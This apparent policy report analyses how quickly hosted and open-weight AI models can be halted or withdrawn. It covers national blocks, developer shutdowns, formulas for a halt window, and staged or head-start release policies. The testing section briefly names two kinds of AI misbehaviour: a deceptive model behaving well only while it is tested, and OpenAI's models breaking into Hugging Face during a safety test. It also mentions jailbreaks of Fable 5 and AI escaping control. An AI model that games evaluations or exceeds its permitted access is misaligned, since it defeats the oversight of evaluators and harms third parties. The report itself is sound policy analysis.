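| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | none | The API |
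| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | The API, for some versions |
| Anthropic at the Pentagon | 7 months from the 2025 contract | up to 6 months | Claude for customers outside government |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | nearly 4 years | 76 days | The user's own API key, and Codex |

People can get around a national block because the model keeps running elsewhere. Italians could use a VPN to appear to OpenAI as visitors from France or the United States. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone, a VPN was useless, and the model's share of its early users' pull requests fell below 1 per cent. Users can get around a developer's shutdown only if the developer leaves another route open, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but not from the API.

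How much it matters that some people evade a national block depends on who they are. If a regulator wants to protect ordinary people's data, a block that stops most of them achieves most of its purpose, even if enthusiasts evade it. But someone planning a cyberattack has a stronger motive than an enthusiast and probably already uses a VPN. So even if a block reduces total use considerably, it is least effective against the people a government would most want to stop.

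A country acting alone also has limited power over a hosted model unless the developer cooperates. The Garante succeeded as far as it did because OpenAI cooperated and wanted to return to the Italian market. DeepSeek at first denied that Italian regulators had any authority over it. If such a developer kept its service running, a government would have to order internet providers to block the site, and users could get around the block with the same tools Italians used in 2023.

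Providers can shut off a model much faster than notice periods suggest. OpenAI cut off Italy within about a day of the Garante's decision, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide less than five hours after the government's letter. The 76 days for Cursor were the longest notice the contract allowed, and the six months for the Pentagon were the time it gave itself to find a replacement. Neither period reflects any technical difficulty in refusing requests.

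Those periods are some evidence of dependence, since the Pentagon's six months is one large customer's estimate of how long it needs. Even in an emergency, an operator that controls access account by account can refuse a dangerous new model to everyone at once and keep an older one running for customers who need time to move, much as OpenAI offered to do for Cursor.

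## Whether speed of spread measures the urgency of a halt

OpenAI offered Cursor 76 days and the Pentagon gave itself six months, both far longer than the days or weeks in which advocates of quick halts want an authority to act. Whether those days or weeks matter depends on what changes while the authority waits. A hosted model usually gains users, whom the operator can cut off at any time, while an open-weight model also gains copies that nobody can recall.

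### A formula for the halt window

One calculation, which is this report's own, can cover both kinds of model. Let $U(T)$ be the amount of use running on hosted servers $T$ days after release, and $C(T)$ the amount running on uncontrolled copies. If a halt switches off a share $k$ of the hosted use, the share of all use that remains is

$$R(T) = \frac{(1-k)\,U(T) + C(T)}{U(T) + C(T)}$$

The halt window lasts until the latest $T$ at which $R(T)$ is still below the limit the authority has chosen.

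If a hosted model has $k = 0.99$ and no uncontrolled copies, $C(T)$ is zero and $U(T)$ cancels out, so 1 per cent of use remains after a halt whether the model has one million users or one billion. With any limit above 1 per cent, the window never closes. A $k$ of 0.99 is realistic when the developer cooperates, since Fable 5 almost disappeared from its early users' pull requests after Anthropic switched it off. One per cent of a billion is still 10 million people, so an authority that worries about absolute numbers should set its limit as a number of users. But it can still pursue any reseller serving those people, in the second year as well as in the first week.

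For an open-weight model, $C(T)$ is above zero as soon as somebody downloads the weights and runs them beyond the reach of the order. If the authority can't accept any uncontrolled use, the window in effect closes at publication. If it can accept some, what matters is the uncontrolled share of use, $c(T) = C(T)/[U(T) + C(T)]$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$R(T) = 1 - k\,[1 - c(T)]$$

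With $k = 0.99$ and a limit of 5 per cent, a halt can still work until uncontrolled copies account for about 4 per cent of use.

This version doesn't include total use, so growth alone can't close the window. Suppose uncontrolled use starts at 1 per cent of hosted use. If both double every six days, their ratio stays the same and the window stays open. If uncontrolled use doubles every six days and hosted use every twelve, the window closes after about 25 days. An authority would therefore need to know how fast uncontrolled use is growing compared with hosted use, which public records don't show.

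Downloads are only a rough measure of $C(T)$. Many are repeat requests from the same machines, and some come from hosting companies that an order could bind. A copy also can't be used until somebody has the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run DeepSeek V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, cost at least $256,000. An unused copy adds little to everyday harms, but a group planning an attack could keep one until it was able to rent the hardware.

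Users can also switch to uncontrolled copies after a halt. Suppose hosting companies handle 97 per cent of a model's use, and customers responsible for a tenth of that respond to a halt by running the weights themselves. Uncontrolled use would then rise from 3 to almost 13 per cent of the original total. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment Corrections*, a framework for restricting or withdrawing models after release, that most large-scale AI use runs on cloud companies' computers. These companies know from their billing who rents large numbers of processors, so an order that bound them could cover some copies that would otherwise be uncontrolled, though probably not the small ones.

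### What a delay adds

Fast growth increases the harm done before a halt. If use doubles every eight days, as ChatGPT's user count appeared to do in its first two months, delaying a halt by eight days doubles daily use by the time of the halt. If use doubles every 38 days, which is a fairer estimate, the same delay increases daily use by 16 per cent.

Total use before the halt is a more important figure, because the halt comes too late to prevent it. Much of the harm from a delay occurs even if use isn't growing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and a halt is delayed from day 8 to day 16. If use stays constant, the second eight days produce as many dangerous answers as the first, so the delay doubles the total. If use doubles every eight days, the second period produces twice as many as the first, so the delay triples the total.

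The table shows how much daily use would have grown between release and withdrawal in six cases, at the two launch rates. O'Brien and colleagues give the times for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced toxic messages, and Galactica, a Meta model that produced fabricated information. The times for DeepSeek's app run from the release of R1.

| Withdrawal | Time after release | Growth in use, doubling every 8 days | Growth in use, doubling every 38 days |
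|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 16 hours | 1.06-fold | 1.01-fold |
| Galactica | 3 days | 1.3-fold | 1.06-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 days | 1.3-fold | 1.06-fold |
| DeepSeek app in Italy | 10 days | 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| DeepSeek app in South Korea | 26 days | 9.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 121 days | 36,000-fold | 9-fold |

The 36,000-fold figure is impossible. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, and doubling every eight days from then on would have given it 23 billion, more than the world's population, by the time Italians lost access. Early doubling times can be useful for judging a delay of a few days, but not the months that a regulator may take.

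The fastest government action in the table took three days. That would have been too late for an open-weight model like Kimi K3, which people could copy within hours.

Switching off Fable 5 worldwide, or ChatGPT in Italy, took no more than about a day. Finding the problem and deciding what to do about it took nearly all the time, and preparation can shorten both. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction, which staff may order it and what customers will use instead. In one of their imagined incidents, a security team concludes by five in the morning that a hack is interfering with customers' requests to a model. Before the team learns that the model itself is responsible, its leader consults the company's plan and orders a shutdown without waking the chief executive.

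### When speed is a useful warning

Fast growth can give an authority less time to learn what a model does. Suppose investigators need two weeks to check a report of a dangerous fault. If use doubles every eight days, it will be 3.4 times as high when they finish, but if it doubles every 28 days, it will be only 1.4 times as high. The extra exposure is a good reason to restrict a fast-growing hosted model sooner, on weaker evidence.

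A developer can restrict a model without halting it. O'Brien and colleagues list milder measures, such as limits on how many requests a user can send, how many people can use a model or how many applications can run on it. A developer can also turn off one feature, or keep the model running only for approved customers. A cap on new users during those two weeks would stop the growth without interrupting existing users' work.

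Growing dependence is another reason to consider speed. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to worsen as more people adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses, and they worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw it. They observe that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn too soon for many products to depend on them. This concern is fair, but evidence from later withdrawals suggests that dependence mostly builds over months. It also varies greatly with what people use the model for. Cutting off one hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients could do more damage than cutting off a million people who use it for recipes.

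The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that some models less capable than the state of the art may still pose systemic risks because of their reach. That makes sense for disinformation or discrimination, where the harm grows with the number of people exposed. But reach, the number of people a model affects now, is different from speed, which is how quickly that number is changing. ChatGPT, for example, has enormous reach although its growth has slowed.

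### Popularity and danger

Claude Mythos Preview worried officials even though it wasn't available to the public. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 to comply with US govt* reports that the model's hacking abilities drew sustained attention from Wall Street and government in April 2026. Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations and didn't plan a general release, so any measure of urgency based on user growth would have ranked it near the bottom.

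People take up a model because it is useful, cheap or fun, and those qualities are poor evidence of how dangerous it is. But some abilities that attract programmers may also attract attackers. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* describes what excited people in Fable 5's first 72 hours. One developer reportedly built a Minecraft clone in a single session, and another had the model reconstruct the workings of a 1989 computer game overnight from its finished program. Nobody has verified these stories, but the second describes a skill that attackers also use, since they take finished programs apart to look for weaknesses. Fast adoption by skilled users may therefore be a reason to test a model again, even if it isn't enough to justify a halt.

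The same adoption figures can be used to argue for opposite conclusions. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, counted over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. He takes these figures as evidence of how much useful experimentation open models allow. Someone who wanted to recall one of those models could cite them as evidence that it was out of control. Either conclusion also requires knowing what the derivatives can do.

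Harm can also happen much faster than software spreads. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a fault in software that only it used. If a model could cause losses that quickly, then however slowly it was spreading, the most urgent task would be to install an automatic cut-off before anyone connected the model to a market.

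Evidence of what a model can do is a better trigger for a halt than how fast the model spreads. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) favours promises to take particular precautions if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. In a biological weapons example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skill to design. The developer then calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except a few safety-critical customers to an older model, regardless of how many people use the new one.

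User numbers still help set priorities. If two hosted models have the same fault and investigators can deal with only one that day, they should start with the one that more people use.

### One capable attacker

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic. For an attack like that, speed of spread affects how soon a capable attacker gets the model, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose one user in ten million has both the intention and the skill to carry out an attack. If $N$ people chosen at random have access, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is

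$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^N$$

$P$ is about 10 per cent with one million users, 63 per cent with ten million, and nearly 100 per cent with 100 million. If use doubles every eight days, the model goes from one million users to ten million in less than four weeks, so a halt in that period could prevent much of the rise in $P$. Once a model has 100 million users, further growth adds almost nothing to this risk.

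However, attackers don't start using models at random times. Someone who has been waiting for a model that can find software flaws will probably try a new one on the first day, when it may have only a few thousand users, so the calculation makes slow growth look safer than it is. A halt can still interrupt an attacker who needs many sessions with a hosted model to prepare, but if the weights are public, it doesn't stop anyone who already has a copy from using the model.

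### Waiting for growth to show

A rule that triggered a halt after a set amount of growth would work especially badly for open-weight models. Suppose an authority acted once a model passed a million downloads. Kimi K2.5 had 100,000 after a week and 1.4 million after 30 days, so the halt would have come more than a week after release. DeepSeek V3.2 had not reached a million after 90 days. In both cases, anyone who wanted the weights would have had plenty of time to download them.

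A lower threshold would catch many harmless models, including small ones that testing software downloads automatically, and it would still measure copying that had already happened. Uploaders could also avoid a threshold by posting the same weights on several pages without naming the parent model. The rule would work better for a hosted model, whose operator has accurate records and can undo the growth, but an authority loses much less by waiting in that case.

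### Time for society to adapt

The value of a halt also depends on how people use the extra time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the wide availability of models with the same ability. During that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

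Her argument starts from the cost of computing. Training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but reproducing any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments can restrict the few companies able to build the most advanced models. But to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands forever, governments would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

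She would use the buffer to strengthen defences, for example by training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She stresses that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that these are only sketches. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

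On this view, a halt can become less urgent while the model becomes more popular. Suppose defenders need four months from a model's release to repair the software it can attack, and open-weight models will match it after six. A halt in the first week protects nearly the whole repair period, while one after three months protects only the last month. After four months, a halt achieves little against this threat, even if the model has ten times as many users as at launch.

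Toner does think short delays before open releases are worth having, because they lengthen the buffer, and she wants better forecasts so that defenders can start sooner. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, because somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure companies might fail to repair their systems in time. This is a serious worry, since the tests of 2026 mostly found lags of four to eight months, and hospitals and water companies can't replace old equipment that fast. Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from AI systems that escaped human control.

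### The case for open release

One response to the difficulty of recalling copies of open-weight models is to withhold the weights of the most capable ones. Brooks, who used to lead public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, argues against this. He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures can't reduce.

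Openness has benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. Outsiders can inspect an open model for hidden faults, specialists can adapt it to their field, and businesses can run it without sending confidential data to the developer. Brooks fears that keeping the best models closed would make everyone depend on a handful of companies. Fable 5's suspension gives this fear some support, since one government's order cut off customers worldwide. Solaiman and colleagues list stable access to an unchanging version among the advantages of running a model locally, so people choose open-weight models partly for the same property that makes them hard to halt.

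Brooks concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release. He accepts this risk partly because in August 2025 he thought the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That view is harder to defend for hacking now that GLM-5.3 has nearly matched Mythos Preview at building working exploits. He also relies on other protections, such as companies that repair software flaws and suppliers that check who buys dangerous materials. Those would still help, but they don't all improve as quickly as the models.

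His standard of proof is the weakest part of the argument. He wants restrictions to rest on confident evidence of harm, but with open weights that evidence may come only after restriction has stopped working. To deal with this, he would accept a requirement that outside experts test the most advanced models before release and that developers document why they decided to publish. CFG wants a similar assessment, but with the burden on developers to prove that publication is safe. Both proposals would have the risks judged before publication, when no one yet knows how fast the model will be downloaded.

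### Testing before release

O'Brien and colleagues call prevention "the best cure", even though they wrote their framework for models already in use. But they give several reasons why testing will miss some dangers. Testers can't try every use, and some problems appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with determined attackers. A deceptive model might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over. Models can also become more capable after release, when people connect them to new tools or developers update them, so a model that passed every test could become dangerous months later.

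Anthropic says that it, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But Amazon's narrower jailbreak came to light within three days of the launch. More testing might have uncovered it, but testers would also have had to agree on whether it was serious enough to delay the release.

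Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing are straining evaluators just as models' abilities become harder to measure. Testing can itself be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), concludes from the limits of testing that regulators should act even earlier, before development begins.

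The US government set up a voluntary review of advanced models' hacking abilities shortly before Fable 5 came out. *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, dates the executive order behind the review to 2 June and says that Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later without it. This is compatible with Anthropic having worked with the government on other tests. The programme allows 30 days for testing, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so a model released on 9 June could not have completed it.

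### The cost of waiting to release

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objects to such delays partly because they cost developers money. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that a company earns back much of a leading model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and push down prices, so each week of delay uses up part of that period. He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred or so companies approved by the government. The Free Press reported that Ball was joining OpenAI at about this time, so he had a personal interest.

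If the profitable period lasts four months and earns the same amount each week, a week's delay costs about 6 per cent of that revenue, and a 30-day review costs about a quarter. This is a substantial loss if only one company waits. If every developer has to wait 30 days, rival models also arrive later, so much of the profitable period is delayed rather than shortened. A voluntary review doesn't assure developers that their rivals will wait, so the careful ones may lose sales to those that skip it.

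A halt after release costs the developer the same kind of revenue and also interrupts its customers. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's 19-day suspension would have taken up about 16 per cent of its most profitable period. Companies that had built the model into their software would have found a 19-day delay to its release much easier to deal with.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release lets a developer earn some revenue while learning how people use the model. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, offers an argument for regulating the pace. Companies learn about a new technology by expanding its use and by waiting. Expansion produces information about the technology's effects but may irreversibly spread something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

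A regulator usually knows less than the company and can't tell how fast the company is learning. The paper shows that, under its assumptions, the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can grow in a given time. The company can still go slower if it discovers a problem. The paper also finds that this is the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would have no reason to abandon it later.

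This is the best theoretical case for paying attention to speed, but it supports a limit set in advance more than a halt triggered by fast growth. Such a limit works well for hosted models, because the operator can gradually admit more users each week. But expansion is also easiest to reverse for these models, so the limit does less to prevent permanent damage. Publishing weights can't be gradual, since the first person to download them can pass them on to everybody else.

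An open-weight developer can instead control who gets the model first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares four release policies in a mathematical model that weighs harm from misuse against the benefits of giving defenders access. It gives each policy a welfare score, with scores closer to zero being better, under a central set of assumptions. It then repeats the comparison under 2,048 other combinations.

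| Policy | Welfare score, central assumptions | Combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the model 1.72 years before everyone else | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, published at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Permanently controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The first two policies are so close that small changes in the assumptions can reverse their order. Giving defenders a head start does better when misuse is more harmful, and publishing at once with safeguards does better when it is moderate. The advantage of publishing at once grows if attackers can quickly find a substitute, because holding the model back then mostly delays the defenders. The percentages also depend on which assumptions are counted as plausible. With a wider range of assumptions, publishing at once with safeguards came first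 in 33.4 per cent of combinations and permanent control in 32.3 per cent.

The figure of 1.72 years, or almost 21 months, looks hard to achieve, because other developers' open-weight models have recently caught up within four to eight months. Safeguarded publication also has a practical problem. CFG warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it at little cost, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. The policy's high score is justified only if the safeguards can withstand both.

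A shorter head start is feasible. Moonshot held back Kimi K3's weights for eleven days, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks. During such a period $C(T)$ is zero, unless someone steals the weights. The developer can also sell access, as Moonshot did, so Ball's objection about lost revenue is weaker. The delay mainly affects people who need to run the model privately.

Eleven days or two weeks is still less time than testers and regulators have needed. The US review allows 30 days, and South Korea suspended new DeepSeek downloads 26 days after R1's release. If Moonshot had kept K3 on its own servers for two months, outside testers could have completed a 30-day review, leaving the company another month to respond before publication.
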